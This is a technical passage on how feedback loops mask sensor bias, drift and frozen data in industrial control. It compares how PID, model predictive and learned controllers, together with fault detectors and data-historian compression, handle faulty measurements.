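Real disturbances shrink by the same factor. A weaker load that would raise the oxygen by 0.5 mg/L without control raises it by 0.1 mg/L when the loop gain is 4. Any tuning or training that makes a loop better at rejecting disturbances therefore also makes it better at hiding a bias. Rewarding a learned policy for staying close to the setpoint encourages both.

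The remaining 0.1 mg/L offset could in principle reveal the sensor's bias, but the oxygen sensor in a standard simulation benchmark for treatment plants has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 mg/L, so the offset becomes visible only after averaging. A policy without integral action also leaves a small offset after every change in load, so operators who are used to such offsets have little reason to suspect the sensor.

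Designers can add integral action to a learned policy by giving it the accumulated error as an input, or by having it output changes in valve position instead of the position itself. In the second design, the valve comes to rest only where the network's output is zero. Suppose the network responds to the oxygen reading alone and, after training, its output is zero at 2.05 mg/L. The reading then settles at 2.05 with or without a bias, so a bias shifts the true oxygen level by its full amount. If the network also receives the current valve position, the reading at which its output is zero can depend on that position, and the policy may behave like proportional feedback again.

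### Loops that correct each other

A second loop that measures something further downstream can partly compensate for a sensor's bias. The Stockholm plant that Samuelsson and colleagues simulated has an ammonium controller that does this. If an oxygen sensor reads high, the bacteria get too little air, the ammonium rises and the ammonium controller raises the oxygen setpoint. Limits on that setpoint kept the controller from compensating for every oxygen bias, contrary to what Samuelsson and colleagues initially expected. When the sensor in the first aerated zone read 1 mg/L low, the minimum setpoint of 1 mg/L meant that the true concentration there could not fall below 2 mg/L at night. The three aerated zones also share one setpoint, so the ammonium controller can't correct one zone without disturbing the other two.

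No outer loop corrects the ammonium sensor. With a setpoint of 1 mg/L and a bias of +1 mg/L, the controller in effect drives the true concentration toward zero. In the simulations, it raised the oxygen setpoints to or near their upper limit during peak loads, which wasted energy. Feedback only partly hides the bias in this case, because the reading stays above the setpoint by the amount of ammonium left in the water.

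### How an MPC absorbs the bias

In a model predictive controller, the prediction correction d serves as integral action. In the first section's example, the model predicted 2.0 mg/L and the sensor read 2.5, so d was +0.5. If the model calculates oxygen from past air flows alone, the controller then chooses an air flow that gives an uncorrected prediction of 1.5. If the model is accurate, the oxygen in the tank falls to 1.5, the sensor reads 2.0 and d stays at +0.5. The corrected prediction and the reading now both equal the setpoint, so the controller stops adjusting the air flow.

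This arrangement is common in industry. According to *A Novel Approach to Disturbance Rejection in Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2021), established products such as dynamic matrix control (DMC) model disturbances as acting at the process output, and designers choose the form of the disturbance model without considering the actual disturbance. This shortcut is reasonable for disturbances in the process, because the controller can still return the output to its setpoint when the form is wrong. If the sensor is biased, however, the controller returns only the reading to the setpoint, and the true output stays off target. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) describes a design for small industrial computers that also uses an estimated disturbance to calculate the controller's targets.

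Controllers built directly from data can behave the same way. *Offset-Free Data-Driven Predictive Control* (Heinze Faro, Nie and Trodden, 2026) studies a controller that has no fitted equations. It stores many short slices of recorded inputs and outputs, and predicts the future by finding a weighted combination of slices that matches the latest measurements. The paper's new version estimates a constant output disturbance and subtracts it from both the recent measurements and the setpoint. If the disturbance is a sensor bias, the target for the true value becomes r − b, as with a PID controller. "Offset-free" refers to the measured output, so when the sensor is biased, removing the measured offset moves the true value away from its setpoint.

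Heinze Faro and colleagues also explain that an MPC's integral action comes from its repeatedly updated disturbance estimate, and that the controller needs one such estimate for each measured output. Many engineers assume that an MPC has integral action whenever it calculates changes in the actuator instead of positions. Summing the changes does integrate, but calculating them involves a subtraction that cancels the summation. Engineers should therefore check how an MPC estimates disturbances to find out whether it will hide a bias completely.

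The correction helps when the faulty instrument measures a disturbance variable. If a flow meter overstates the load entering the tank, the MPC supplies too much air at first. The healthy oxygen sensor then reads above the prediction, d becomes positive, and the controller removes the extra air.

### Where the evidence goes

A bias hidden in the controlled measurement still affects the quantities that the loop does not hold constant. In the oxygen balance from the first section, a bias of +0.5 mg/L lowered the required transfer coefficient by 7 per cent, which would show up in the blowers' electricity use and perhaps in the outgoing ammonium.

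In other processes the bias wastes energy. *Sensor Fault Detection with Bayesian Networks* examined 92 pairs of temperature sensors in the reactors of an industrial hydrocracker, a refinery unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. In 16 pairs the two sensors differed by more than 2 K. An offset of 5.5 K would waste an estimated 5.79 terajoules a year in a small unit, or about 180 kilowatts on average.

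Actuator signals are often the easiest of these clues to use. In the electrolyser studied by Ait Ziane and colleagues, the settled current at a known supply voltage is proportional to the control signal sent to the power converter. Their method calculates the expected current from this signal and compares it with the reading. When the two differ by more than 0.5 A, it subtracts the estimated fault from the control error. This brought the true current back to the setpoint in both simulations. But the method depends on a stable relation between signal and current, so an ageing stack that needed a stronger signal for the same current could look like a faulty sensor.

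#### Air flow in the wastewater benchmark

An aeration tank is harder because air flow rises and falls with the load every day. Corominas, Villez and colleagues (2010), in *Performance Evaluation of Fault Detection Methods for Wastewater Treatment Processes*, compared detection methods on a simulated plant with five tanks and realistic changes in load and temperature. They used a simulation because nobody can know the true value behind a real sensor over a long period. The oxygen sensors in the fourth and fifth tanks had the same sequence of sudden shifts, which affected them 26 per cent of the time. Only the fifth tank's sensor was in a control loop, which had a setpoint of 2 mg/L.

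The team applied five control charts, which raise an alarm when a signal or a statistic derived from it leaves its normal range. One used the raw signal, another used a moving average weighted towards recent values, and the other three used the difference between the signal and that average. Each chart monitored the uncontrolled oxygen reading, the controlled oxygen reading or the oxygen transfer coefficient, which stands in for air flow in the simulation. The team trained the charts on 245 days of data, then evaluated them over 364 days with a reliability score from 0 to 100 per cent. Each false alarm and each missed fault lowered the score, and late or intermittent detection lowered it further.

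Scores ranged from about 40 per cent for a chart on the uncontrolled oxygen reading to 100 per cent for a chart on the transfer coefficient. Whenever a shift began, the controller cut the air, so the coefficient dropped sharply. On the controlled oxygen reading, one of the better charts detected the faults only after a long delay, near the end of each event. The same chart did much better on the transfer coefficient, though it missed one fault of about ten days and raised false alarms in two other periods. Narrowing its limits in cold weather, when the signal varies less, improved its performance further.

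The charts performed worst on the uncontrolled reading, which seems to contradict the masking argument. This is probably because an uncontrolled oxygen concentration varies widely with the load, which hides the shift. A controlled concentration is nearly flat, so the brief jumps at the start and end of each fault stand out. The comparison included only shifts, so the result may not apply to slow drifts, which have no such jumps.

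The size of the shifts also made the task easier. The benchmark's default shift is 2 mg/L, so with a setpoint of 2 mg/L the controller has to drive the true oxygen concentration towards zero, which changes the air flow drastically. A bias of 0.5 mg/L would change the air flow by only a few per cent. In a real plant, how much oxygen a given air flow transfers depends on the site and the composition of the wastewater, which Samuelsson and colleagues describe as difficult to assess.

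#### A detector for ammonium drift

To find smaller faults, a detector has to calculate how much air the plant should need. Tena, Peñarrocha-Alós and colleagues, in *Ammonium Sensor Fault Detection in Wastewater Treatment Plants*, did this for a sensor that slowly loses gain as dirt builds up on it. The sensor reads low, the controller supplies less air and the true ammonium concentration rises above its setpoint. Their model predicts the ammonium every minute from two inputs, the oxygen transfer coefficient and the flow entering the plant:

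prediction = constant + weighted past predictions + weighted past values of u, u², Q, Q² and Q × u

where u is the transfer coefficient and Q is the inflow. The model uses its own past predictions instead of past ammonium measurements. If it used the measurements, its predictions would tend to follow the drifting sensor.

The detector subtracts the prediction from the measurement, then smooths the difference because the ammonium concentration of the incoming water is unmeasured and follows daily and weekly cycles. It raises an alarm when the smoothed difference exceeds twice the largest value found in fault-free data. Going from almost no smoothing to very heavy smoothing lowered this threshold from 0.83 mg/L to 0.047 mg/L, but heavy smoothing also delays the alarm. Tena and colleagues simulated gain losses of 0.7, 2.8, 7 and 28 per cent a week, and found that smoothing times of 1 to 10 days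 were a good choice for limiting the ammonium discharged before detection.

Slow fouling can take weeks to detect. As a rough example, suppose the ammonium setpoint is 4 mg/L and the detector needs a difference of 0.2 mg/L. The true concentration must reach 4.2 mg/L, which happens when the sensor has lost about 4.8 per cent of its gain. This takes a little over a day if the sensor loses 28 per cent of its gain a week, but almost seven weeks if it loses 0.7 per cent a week, not counting the delay from smoothing.

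The detector can also mistake a change in the wastewater for a fault. If the incoming ammonium concentration falls while the flow stays the same, the controller again reduces the air and the reading stays at its setpoint. The reduced air raises the model's prediction, just as it would if the sensor had lost gain. A summer holiday like the one at Bromma could cause such a change for weeks, too long for the smoothing to remove.

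#### Temperature sensors in buildings

*BRICK-Automated Virtual Temperature Sensors for Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation, and Discrimination* (Chahine and Noura, 2026) analyses a year of simulated heating and ventilation data from a central air-handling unit whose supply-air thermometer was wrong by 2 or 4 °C in either direction. The faulty readings stayed in their usual range, but their relation to other measurements changed. The correlation between supply-air temperature and upstream mixed-air temperature was −0.33 without a fault, −0.74 with a bias of +2 °C and +0.86 with a bias of −2 °C.

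Chahine and Noura first tried an energy balance that compares the mixed-air temperature with the temperature expected from blending outdoor and returning air. They scored each method from 0 to 1 on how well it separated faulty days from normal ones, where 0.5 is equal to guessing. The balance scored between 0.33 and 0.53. It doesn't include the supply-air temperature, and the controller's response left both sides of the equation in rough agreement. A balance is useful only if the suspect sensor's error makes the two sides disagree, either directly or by changing another quantity in the equation.

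They then trained a separate model for each thermometer to predict its reading from the other measurements, including valve and damper positions. The largest prediction errors gave a score of 0.9992 for a bias of +2 °C and 1.0 for the other three biases. With a fixed alarm threshold, the method caught 83 per cent of days with the +2 °C bias and raised no false alarms. It was less reliable at locating the fault. With a bias of 2 °C in either direction, it pointed more strongly to the healthy mixed-air thermometer than to the faulty one.

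The faults were easier to spot than they would be in a real building because the faulty and fault-free simulations used the same weather on the same dates. Chahine and Noura also tested only constant biases, not drift.

### What a model learns from the records

The same masking affects learned controllers before they operate, because their training data often come from plants under feedback control. If an oxygen sensor read 0.5 mg/L high throughout the recording, the historian contains months of readings near 2.0 and no obvious sign of trouble. A model trained on those records learns that a transfer coefficient of about 9.3 per hour keeps the tank at 2.0 mg/L, when the true concentration at that coefficient is 1.5. Testing on held-out data doesn't reveal the error if the same sensor supplied the test data. A reinforcement-learning reward calculated from the reading is likewise highest when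 the true concentration is 1.5.

A model based on physical equations might reveal the error because, unlike a neural network, it has parameters with clear physical meanings. Rewriting the oxygen balance in terms of the biased reading changes the saturation concentration from 9 to 9.5 mg/L. If the air flow varies enough and the bacteria's oxygen consumption is known, fitting the model to the records would give 9.5, which an engineer could compare with the physical value.

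Drift is harder for a model to learn correctly because the relation between recorded oxygen and air flow changes during the recording. As the bias grows to 0.5 mg/L over two months, the recorded oxygen stays at 2.0 mg/L and the air flow slowly falls. A model with water temperature among its inputs may fit the fall as a seasonal effect.

Even with a perfect sensor, feedback makes records less informative. If the controller holds oxygen at 2.0 while the load moves the transfer coefficient between 8 and 12 per hour, a simple regression shows no effect of air on oxygen. *Closed-Loop Koopman Operator Approximation* (2023) explains that the controller also reacts to measurement noise, so the recorded actions are correlated with that noise, and a fit that ignores the controller has a larger systematic error. The paper instead uses the setpoint as the model's input, since it doesn't depend on the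 noise. This does not correct a constant sensor bias, because with integral action the reading follows the setpoint whatever the bias is.

The detectors described above share a weakness. They all learned normal behaviour from data that their designers knew to be free of faults, but plant records may contain faults that nobody noticed. If the ammonium sensor had already lost 10 per cent of its gain when Tena and colleagues' detector was learning, the detector's predictions would match the low readings, and it might raise its first alarm when someone cleaned the sensor and the readings rose.

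## How control systems handle bad values, and what learned controllers do instead

Most of the fault detectors described so far are research designs. In an ordinary plant, the first protection against a bad measurement is a series of simple checks in the transmitter, the DCS and the controller. A learned controller added to the plant benefits from these checks only if its designers give it the results.

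### Checks between the sensor and the controller

A transmitter can report its own failure through the current it sends. NAMUR, an association of automation users in the process industries, sets out the convention in its recommendation NE 43. Currents from 3.8 to 20.5 mA carry a measurement, while a current of 3.6 mA or less, or 21 mA or more, signals a failure. For an oxygen transmitter with a range of 0 to 10 mg/L, the measurement band corresponds to readings from about −0.1 to 10.3 mg/L. A broken wire gives 0 mA, so it also registers as a failure. An engineer has to configure the DCS to recognise the failure currents. If the DCS instead converts every current below 4 mA to a reading of zero, the controller treats a low failure current as a tank without oxygen and turns the blowers up to their limit.

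A second recommendation, NE 107, sorts an instrument's self-diagnosis into four categories: failure, function check, out of specification and maintenance required. "Function check" means the reading is temporarily invalid, for example during maintenance. A transmitter that sent this signal during automatic cleaning would warn the DCS about false rises like those at Bromma. Self-diagnosis covers what an instrument can measure about itself, such as the temperature of its electronics. An oxygen transmitter usually has no second oxygen measurement to reveal the effect of biofilm.

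The DCS or the controller's input code can then test the number itself:

range check: lowest plausible value ≤ reading ≤ highest plausible value

rate-of-change check: size of (reading now − previous reading) ≤ largest plausible step

frozen-value check: highest − lowest reading in a time window ≥ smallest plausible movement

The range check, with an upper limit of 8 mg/L, and the rate-of-change check, with a maximum allowed step of 1 mg/L, would both reject the spike to 9.0 mg/L in the first section's table. A simple rate-of-change check would also reject the correct reading that followed, because it is 7 mg/L below the spike. The frozen-value check depends heavily on the chosen window and threshold.

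The result of these checks accompanies the measurement as its quality status. Fieldbus networks, which connect digital instruments to the DCS, send a status with each value. OPC, the usual standard for passing data from a DCS to other programs, supplies a value, a quality and a timestamp. The quality includes a detailed code, such as "sensor failure" or "last known value". Even a good status doesn't guarantee a live measurement. In the older version of OPC, if an operator types in a number to replace a disconnected input, that number can have the status "good, local override", and a program that checks only for "good" will treat it as a measurement.

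### What a PID loop does with a bad input

A PID block can respond to a bad status by holding its last output, moving to a preset output or leaving the valve to the operator. Rockwell Automation's *Processing Faults*, a page from the manual for one of its PID instructions, describes the last option. When the measurement is bad, the block stops its control calculation and disables automatic mode and cascade mode, in which another controller supplies the setpoint. It then switches to manual, unless it is already in one of two special override modes. An operator or a program then sets the output.

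Stopping the calculation keeps integral action from driving the valve to its limit in response to a false error. But the block also clears its high, low, rate-of-change and deviation alarms for the measurement. This is reasonable, since those alarms would otherwise respond to an invalid number, but it leaves the low-oxygen alarm off while the oxygen concentration is unknown, so the operators need a separate alarm for the failed instrument.

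Holding the output is safe only while the load stays about the same. In the first section's oxygen balance, a transfer coefficient of 10 per hour kept the tank at 2.0 mg/L while the bacteria consumed 70 mg/L per hour. If the air flow stays fixed while the morning load raises consumption to 85, the concentration falls to 0.5 mg/L. A preset high air flow with a coefficient of 14 would keep it at about 2.9 mg/L under the same load, but would waste electricity at night. The right response depends on the process, and an engineer has to choose it before the sensor fails.

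### What a commercial MPC does

DMCplus, a commercial MPC product from AspenTech, has a more detailed set of rules. *Puesta en marcha de herramienta de control DMC en una planta*, Cuadrado Alvarado's degree project on commissioning the controller at a laboratory plant, reproduces AspenTech's list of its settings. DMCplus calls controlled variables "dependent", and manipulated and disturbance variables "independent". Every cycle, it checks each controlled variable and records the result in an entry called DEPSTA.

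| DEPSTA | Meaning |
|---|---|
| −2 | An engineer has switched the variable off |
| −1 | Bad for prediction and control |
| 0 | Good for prediction and control |
| 1 | Good for prediction, bad for control |
| 2 | Use the predicted value between measurements |
| 3 | Keep predicting, but use neither the value nor the prediction for control |

The last two states apply to intermittent signals, such as those from analyzers. A variable gets a status of −1 if its measurement is flagged as bad, its value lies outside the validity limits an engineer has set, or an operator has switched it off. The controller then runs without that variable. A similar entry, INDSTA, covers the independent variables. If DMCplus can no longer move a manipulated variable, for example because an operator has put the loop below it in manual, the controller treats that variable as a disturbance and plans with the other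 manipulated variables.

Two groups of settings determine when the whole controller turns off. CRIDEP and CRIIND mark individual variables as critical, and the controller turns off if a critical variable becomes unavailable for any reason. NGDDEP and NGDMAN set the minimum numbers of good controlled and manipulated variables, and the controller also turns off if either count falls below its minimum. By default, no variable is critical and both minimums are 1. With these defaults, a controller with 20 controlled variables can lose 19 of them without these settings turning it off.

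The choice of critical variables matters because the controller stops enforcing limits on any variable it drops. If the sensor fails for an oxygen variable that is not marked as critical, an MPC that minimises electricity use loses its lower oxygen limit and can keep reducing the air supply unless another limit, such as one on ammonium, prevents it. An engineer should therefore mark oxygen as critical in such a plant, even though this makes shutdowns more frequent.

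Turning off an MPC is a form of shedding, the automatic fall-back to a simpler mode. The basic loops in the DCS can keep running without it. DMCplus doesn't turn itself back on after a critical error, and in the normal configuration an operator has to request a restart. AspenTech strongly recommends a watchdog timer in the DCS that the controller resets every cycle. If the controller stops running, the timer expires and alerts the operators. While DMCplus is running, a limit on the size of each move slows the effect of a bad measurement, but repeated moves in the same direction can still take the process far from its target.

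### A slow fault that passes every check

Slow drift, one of the silent faults described in the first section, gets through all these layers because none of them compares the reading with the true value. For example, an oxygen sensor that sends a reading every minute might develop a bias of +0.5 mg/L over 30 days. The reading stays near the setpoint of 2.0 mg/L, so the current remains near 7.2 mA and the range check passes. The bias grows by about 0.00001 mg/L per minute, far below a rate limit of 1 mg/L. Random noise keeps the value moving, so it doesn't look frozen. The quality status is good, the PID block stays in automatic, DEPSTA stays at 0 and the critical switch has nothing to act on.

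DMCplus does record a clue in ACPRER, its accumulated prediction error, which sums the differences between predicted and measured values since the predictions were last restarted. It is essentially the prediction correction d with the opposite sign. AspenTech recommends watching ACPRER instead of the error in each cycle because the sum shows persistent errors more clearly. In this example, the error in one cycle is too small to distinguish from noise, but ACPRER reaches about −0.5 mg/L by the end of the month if the model predicts oxygen from air flow alone.

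The documentation attributes changes in ACPRER to a mismatch between the model and the process, or to an unmeasured disturbance. It doesn't mention faulty sensors, so an engineer who follows it would look for the cause in the process. Restarting the predictions also resets ACPRER to the current cycle's error, which erases the month's evidence from the entry. AspenTech presents ACPRER as a value to monitor, not as a condition for turning the controller off.

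Mark Darby, a consultant interviewed in a magazine column also titled *Model Predictive Control*, recommends plotting the correction over time to check the model. Darby also advises engineers to investigate when an MPC starts running against an unfamiliar set of limits, since the cause could be a wrong limit setting, a change in the process or an instrument problem. Darby says many MPCs are in service more than 90 per cent of the time but considers that figure an insufficient measure of performance, and a slowly drifting sensor would not lower it.

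### Why a network cannot simply drop an input

A neural network multiplies each input by a set of weights and adds up the results, so it needs a number for every input. If the input code passes on the marker for "not a number", the marker normally spreads through the calculation and the network produces no valid action. The code therefore has to supply some number, whose meaning depends on how the designers scaled the inputs. If they subtracted the training average of 2.0 mg/L from each oxygen reading, a zero means 2.0 mg/L. If they divided readings from 0 to 10 mg/L by 10, a zero means that the tank contains no oxygen. Substituting zero for a failed sensor's reading could therefore leave the air flow unchanged in the first design and raise it to its maximum in the second.

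In a DMCplus model, each pair of independent and dependent variables has its own response curve, so when a controlled variable drops out, the curves for the others remain usable. A network's weights, by contrast, come from training with all the inputs present. In the earlier example of a policy with two equally weighted thermometers, replacing one temperature deviation with zero halves the policy's response to a real temperature change, because the other thermometer's weight doesn't increase to compensate. Training separately for every combination of failures is impractical in a large system, because 50 sensors have about 10¹⁵ combinations of working and failed instruments.

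An MPC with a learned model falls between these cases. Its optimiser can ignore a failed controlled variable, but if the network uses that variable's past values to predict the others, the input code still has to supply replacement values.

A network receives a measurement's quality status only if the designers add it as an input, and learns to use it only if the training data include failures. Designers could instead add an input-checking layer, a separate program that tests each measurement before the network receives it. The program could use rules like those in DMCplus: validity limits, a list of critical inputs and a minimum number of good inputs. If a critical input failed, the program would return control to the DCS. If a less important input failed, the program would have to supply a substitute value, and any error in that value would affect the network's control actions.

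### Commercial cooling systems

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed published account of input problems in a working learned controller. The team, from Google, DeepMind and the equipment company Trane, tested a controller called BCOOLER on the chilled-water plants of a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. Each test lasted three months, and BCOOLER usually alternated daily with the existing rule-based controller. BCOOLER cut energy use by about 9 per cent at one site and 13 per cent at the other.

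Every five minutes, BCOOLER reads 50 measurements and evaluates up to 100,000 combinations of settings. Ten neural networks predict the energy use and 24 constrained quantities, such as water temperatures, for each combination. The controller discards combinations predicted to break a limit and usually picks the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty when the networks disagree. It then sends these settings to the building's control system, which applies its own safety checks and runs the equipment.

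Luo and colleagues found missing values, physically impossible readings, sudden jumps, stuck sensors and mismatched units in the buildings' data. They repaired some of the data by recalculating values or inferring them from other measurements, and left the rest out of the training set. They used the problems from the first site as a checklist for the second.

Similar problems appeared during live control, and automatic checks caught many of them. For example, if a measurement was missing from the current five-minute window, the software could fill a short gap with an earlier value from a set look-back period. The team found other problems only by studying BCOOLER's performance closely or noticing that the building's system had removed it from control. Luo and colleagues don't report how often this happened, how long the look-back period was, or how much the checks improved control. They considered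 it infeasible to compare performance with and without individual features, because changing weather and loads would have required much longer tests.

The existing rule-based controller served as the fall-back. It took over automatically if BCOOLER violated a constraint by more than the permitted amount or failed to produce any action, and people on either side could also switch BCOOLER off. As with DMCplus, somebody then had to turn it back on. Neither automatic trigger tests a sensor directly. If the upper limit on water temperature was 45°F and a sensor stuck at 50°F, BCOOLER might reject every action and return control, but it could stay in control if the sensor stuck at 44°F.

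BCOOLER also learned to compensate for a disagreement between two sensors. The 45°F limit applied to a sensor in the main supply pipe, while each chiller regulated its water with its own sensor. In one instance, the chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the main one, and BCOOLER learned that it could set the chiller to 47°F and still keep the main reading at 45°F. Luo and colleagues describe this as correcting for miscalibration, and it saved the chiller unnecessary work if the main sensor was right. But the networks learned only the relation between the two readings. If the main sensor read 2°F low, the water was actually at 47°F, above the limit, even though the sensor showed 45°F.

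*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the evidence for BCOOLER comes from two field experiments, not a lasting, widespread deployment. Google's earlier system for its own data centres had been in routine use for months when Gamble and Gao (2018) described it in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. The survey doesn't count that system as confirmed reinforcement learning, but the system is still a learned controller because neural networks predict the effects of its actions.

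Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, including continuous monitoring of constraints, automatic transfer to a neutral state after a violation, and fixed rules as a backup. Two layers also check each action, one in the cloud and one at the data centre. None of the eight mechanisms checks the sensors, although the system reads thousands of them, and Gamble and Gao don't explain what happens when one fails. If both layers rely on the same biased temperature reading, checking an action twice gives little protection against the error.

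### The distillation column in Yokkaichi

The learned policy at the ENEOS Materials plant directly sets two valves on a column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. It has to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Yokogawa and JSR, which then owned the plant, reported that the policy ran the column for 35 days in the first field test (Yokogawa, 2022). ENEOS Materials took over the business and formally adopted the controller (Yokogawa, 2023). By 2026, the controller had run for more than four years without model-related problems, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa.

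The companies introduced the policy gradually. They trained it on a simulator and checked its behaviour against past operating data, including periods with problems. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and entered the accepted valve settings themselves. After the policy took direct control, rule-based limits constrained it, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks (automatic protections that block or stop unsafe operation) stayed active. Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, also mentions maintenance to prepare the unit's instruments.

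These accounts don't explain what the policy does when a level or temperature measurement fails. Yokogawa's report on the field test mentions planned responses to malfunctions of the AI system, but gives no details. The test used an OPC interface, which can carry quality status, but the report doesn't say whether the policy or any software in front of it used that status. The plant may have rules that weren't published. FDMA (2021), a summary by Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency of reliability assessments of industrial AI projects, devotes a chapter to the Yokogawa and JSR system.

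Four years of operation is strong evidence that the policy works in normal service, but weaker evidence of how it handles sensor faults, because the published accounts don't report how many occurred or how the plant dealt with them. As a general fallback, plant staff can stop the AI and return to normal DCS operation, as they explain in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. Before the project, conventional automation had failed to control the two valves satisfactorily, and operators adjusted them about every 15 minutes. Stopping the policy would therefore probably mean returning to manual adjustment, whereas BCOOLER's buildings had an automatic controller ready to take over.

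### An early neural network with sensor validation

Engineers were already combining neural networks with input checks in the 1990s. *Virtual continuous emission monitoring system with sensor validation*, an American patent from that decade, describes a soft sensor for industrial air pollution. Emissions analyzers were expensive and needed frequent calibration, which could take hours, but regulations allowed them to be out of service for at most 10 per cent of the time. The patent's solution was to connect an analyzer temporarily, train a network to predict its output from the plant's other measurements and control settings, and then remove the analyzer. The plant's control system could also use the prediction.

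A second network checked the inputs by using all the sensor readings to predict what each one should be. If a sensor failed the check, the system raised an alarm and replaced its reading with the predicted value. The checking network also received the predicted value in place of the faulty reading.

This last step matters because the network uses a sensor's own reading to help predict that sensor's value. Suppose a prediction is 40 per cent of the sensor's own reading plus 60 per cent of an estimate from the other sensors, and both are normally 100 °C. If the sensor reads 110 °C, the prediction is 104 °C, so the fault appears to be only 6 °C. When the system feeds the prediction back as the input, the next result is 101.6 °C, and repeating the calculation brings the substitute towards 100 °C, where it no longer depends on the failed sensor.

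The method works only if the fault is large enough to trigger the check and the other sensors are reliable. The patent also provides for checks with a portable analyzer, and for retraining if changes in the plant or a degraded measuring device make the predictions incorrect. If an input sensor has degraded, retraining builds its error into the network, as training on biased plant records does.

### How the controllers compare

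The table compares typical responses to a fault in a controlled measurement. The responses are those of a PID block with integral action that goes to manual on a bad status, an MPC with rules like those of DMCplus, and a learned policy that receives several measurements. The input-checking layer in the last column reads the quality status, applies the three simple checks, and then substitutes a value or returns control to the DCS.

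| Fault | PID | MPC | Learned controller without input checks | Learned controller with input checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure current, marked bad | Goes to manual | Drops the variable, or turns off if it is critical | Acts on whatever number the input code supplies | Uses a substitute or returns control |
| Value outside the plausible range, marked good | Acts on it unless the DCS rejects it | Drops the variable, or turns off if it is critical | Acts on it, possibly after clipping it | Uses a substitute or returns control |
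| Spike within the range | Reacts briefly unless the DCS rejects it | Reacts briefly, within its move limit | Reacts, for longer if it stores past readings | Rejects it if the step is too large |
| Missing value, marked bad | Goes to manual | Drops the variable, or turns off if it is critical | Acts on a filler value, or produces no valid action | Uses a substitute or returns control |
| Frozen value, marked good | Moves the valve towards a limit unless the value equals the setpoint | Keeps acting on the false value | Keeps acting on the false value | Responds only if the frozen-value check detects it |
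| Small bias or slow drift, marked good | Holds the true value away from the setpoint | Holds the true value away from its target | Shifts the true value by an amount that depends on the policy | Usually the same as without checks |

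## Frozen and stale data

A reading can stop changing because the instrument is broken, the connection has failed, or a working system is saving bandwidth or disk space. A sensor may stick, for example when a float catches on its guide, while the transmitter keeps sending the same number. If the link to a working sensor fails, the controller may receive a stale value. A data server that sends only changes also leaves the controller with a repeated number, although nothing is wrong. The historian discards many readings and fills the gaps with straight lines when someone requests the data, which affects training data rather than live control.

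### Telling a dead link from a steady process

Suppose a controller has read 2.00 mg/L of oxygen every minute for an hour. The oxygen level in the tank may be steady, or the link may have failed 59 minutes ago, and the number alone can't show which. A timestamp that records when the instrument took the reading can help, as can a heartbeat, a counter that the sending system increases every few seconds whatever the process is doing.

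| Situation | Timestamp | Heartbeat |
|---|---|---|
| Steady process, server sends every reading | New | Advances |
| Stuck sensor, server sends every reading | New | Advances |
| Steady process, server sends only changes | Old | Advances |
| Dead link, server holds the last value | Old, or misleadingly new | Stops |

A stuck sensor passes both checks because they test only the link. The heartbeat has to start at the far end of the link, because a counter generated by the data server keeps advancing when the connection between the server and the DCS fails.

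A server can give an old value a new timestamp. The OPC Foundation's *Data Access status codes* include one for a value that is still displayed after communication has failed. The server's timestamp then records when the connection was last checked, and the time when the value was last known to be true is lost. A program that ignores the status and calculates the reading's age from this timestamp will treat an old value as fresh. According to a column in Control Global, a historian's timestamps may come from the DCS, the OPC server or the historian itself, and it is often unclear which.

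An old timestamp is easier to interpret when there is a maximum time between transmissions. Blevins, in *PID Advances in Industrial Control*, gives such a rule for battery-powered wireless transmitters, which send a reading if it differs from the last one sent by more than a set amount or if a set refresh time has passed. With a refresh time of one minute, three minutes without a transmission point to a fault in the transmitter or the link rather than a steady process.

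A heartbeat is useful only if its loss triggers an alarm. On 24 January 2021, a software fault spread through the control-room computers of AEMO, Australia's electricity grid and market operator. AEMO (2021) reports that the system detected two heartbeat delays, of 15.7 and 3.2 seconds, within five minutes of the fault, but had no alarm for them. About two hours later the control rooms lost their data for 55 minutes. Operators asked generators to leave automatic control and follow their targets manually, and the grid remained secure. AEMO's *Multiple incidents impacting NEM SCADA* (2024) reviews 18 failures of this kind. In five of them no alarm sounded, and control-room staff noticed the problem themselves.

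### Exception reporting

Many data systems reduce traffic with exception reporting, which AVEVA's *Exception reporting* explains for the company's PI historian. The program that collects readings ignores a new one if it is within a set distance, the deadband, of the last reported value. When a reading falls outside the deadband, the program sends it together with the reading just before it.

The extra reading prevents a false ramp. Suppose the program reports 2.00 mg/L at minute 0, the oxygen stays near that level, and at minute 10 it jumps to 2.60. A straight line between the two reports would put the oxygen at 2.30 at minute 5. With the reading from minute 9 included, the record shows a steady level and then a jump.

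The filter distorts small, slow changes more. If the oxygen rises from 2.00 mg/L by 0.01 mg/L per minute and the deadband is 0.05, the first reading to get through is 2.06 at minute 6. A controller behind this filter receives 2.00 for six readings in a row and then a step of 0.06. An oscillation of 0.04 mg/L on either side of 2.00 never gets through.

### Swinging-door compression

The historian then decides which of the reported values to keep. AVEVA's *Compression testing* describes the common method, swinging-door compression. It uses the last stored value, the most recent value (the snapshot) and the value that has just arrived:

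1. Draw two lines from the last stored value, one to a point a set distance above the snapshot and the other to a point the same distance below it. The slopes of these lines are the limits.
2. Draw a third line from the last stored value to the new value.
3. If the third slope lies between the limits, discard the snapshot and make the new value the snapshot. Recalculate the limits, which may narrow but never widen.
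4. If the third slope lies outside the limits, store the snapshot, make the new value the snapshot and start again from the value just stored.

The set distance is called the compression deviation, and AVEVA advises making it at least twice the exception deadband. The next table uses a compression deviation of 0.2 mg/L. With the deadband of 0.05, every reading in the table would get past exception reporting.

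| Minute | Reading (mg/L) | Slope limits (mg/L per minute) | Slope to new reading | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | none | none | Store 2.00 |
| 1 | 2.10 | none | none | Make 2.10 the snapshot |
| 2 | 2.00 | −0.10 to 0.30 | 0.00 | Discard 2.10 |
| 3 | 1.90 | −0.10 to 0.10 | −0.03 | Discard 2.00 from minute 2 |
| 4 | 2.00 | −0.10 to 0.03 | 0.00 | Discard 1.90 |
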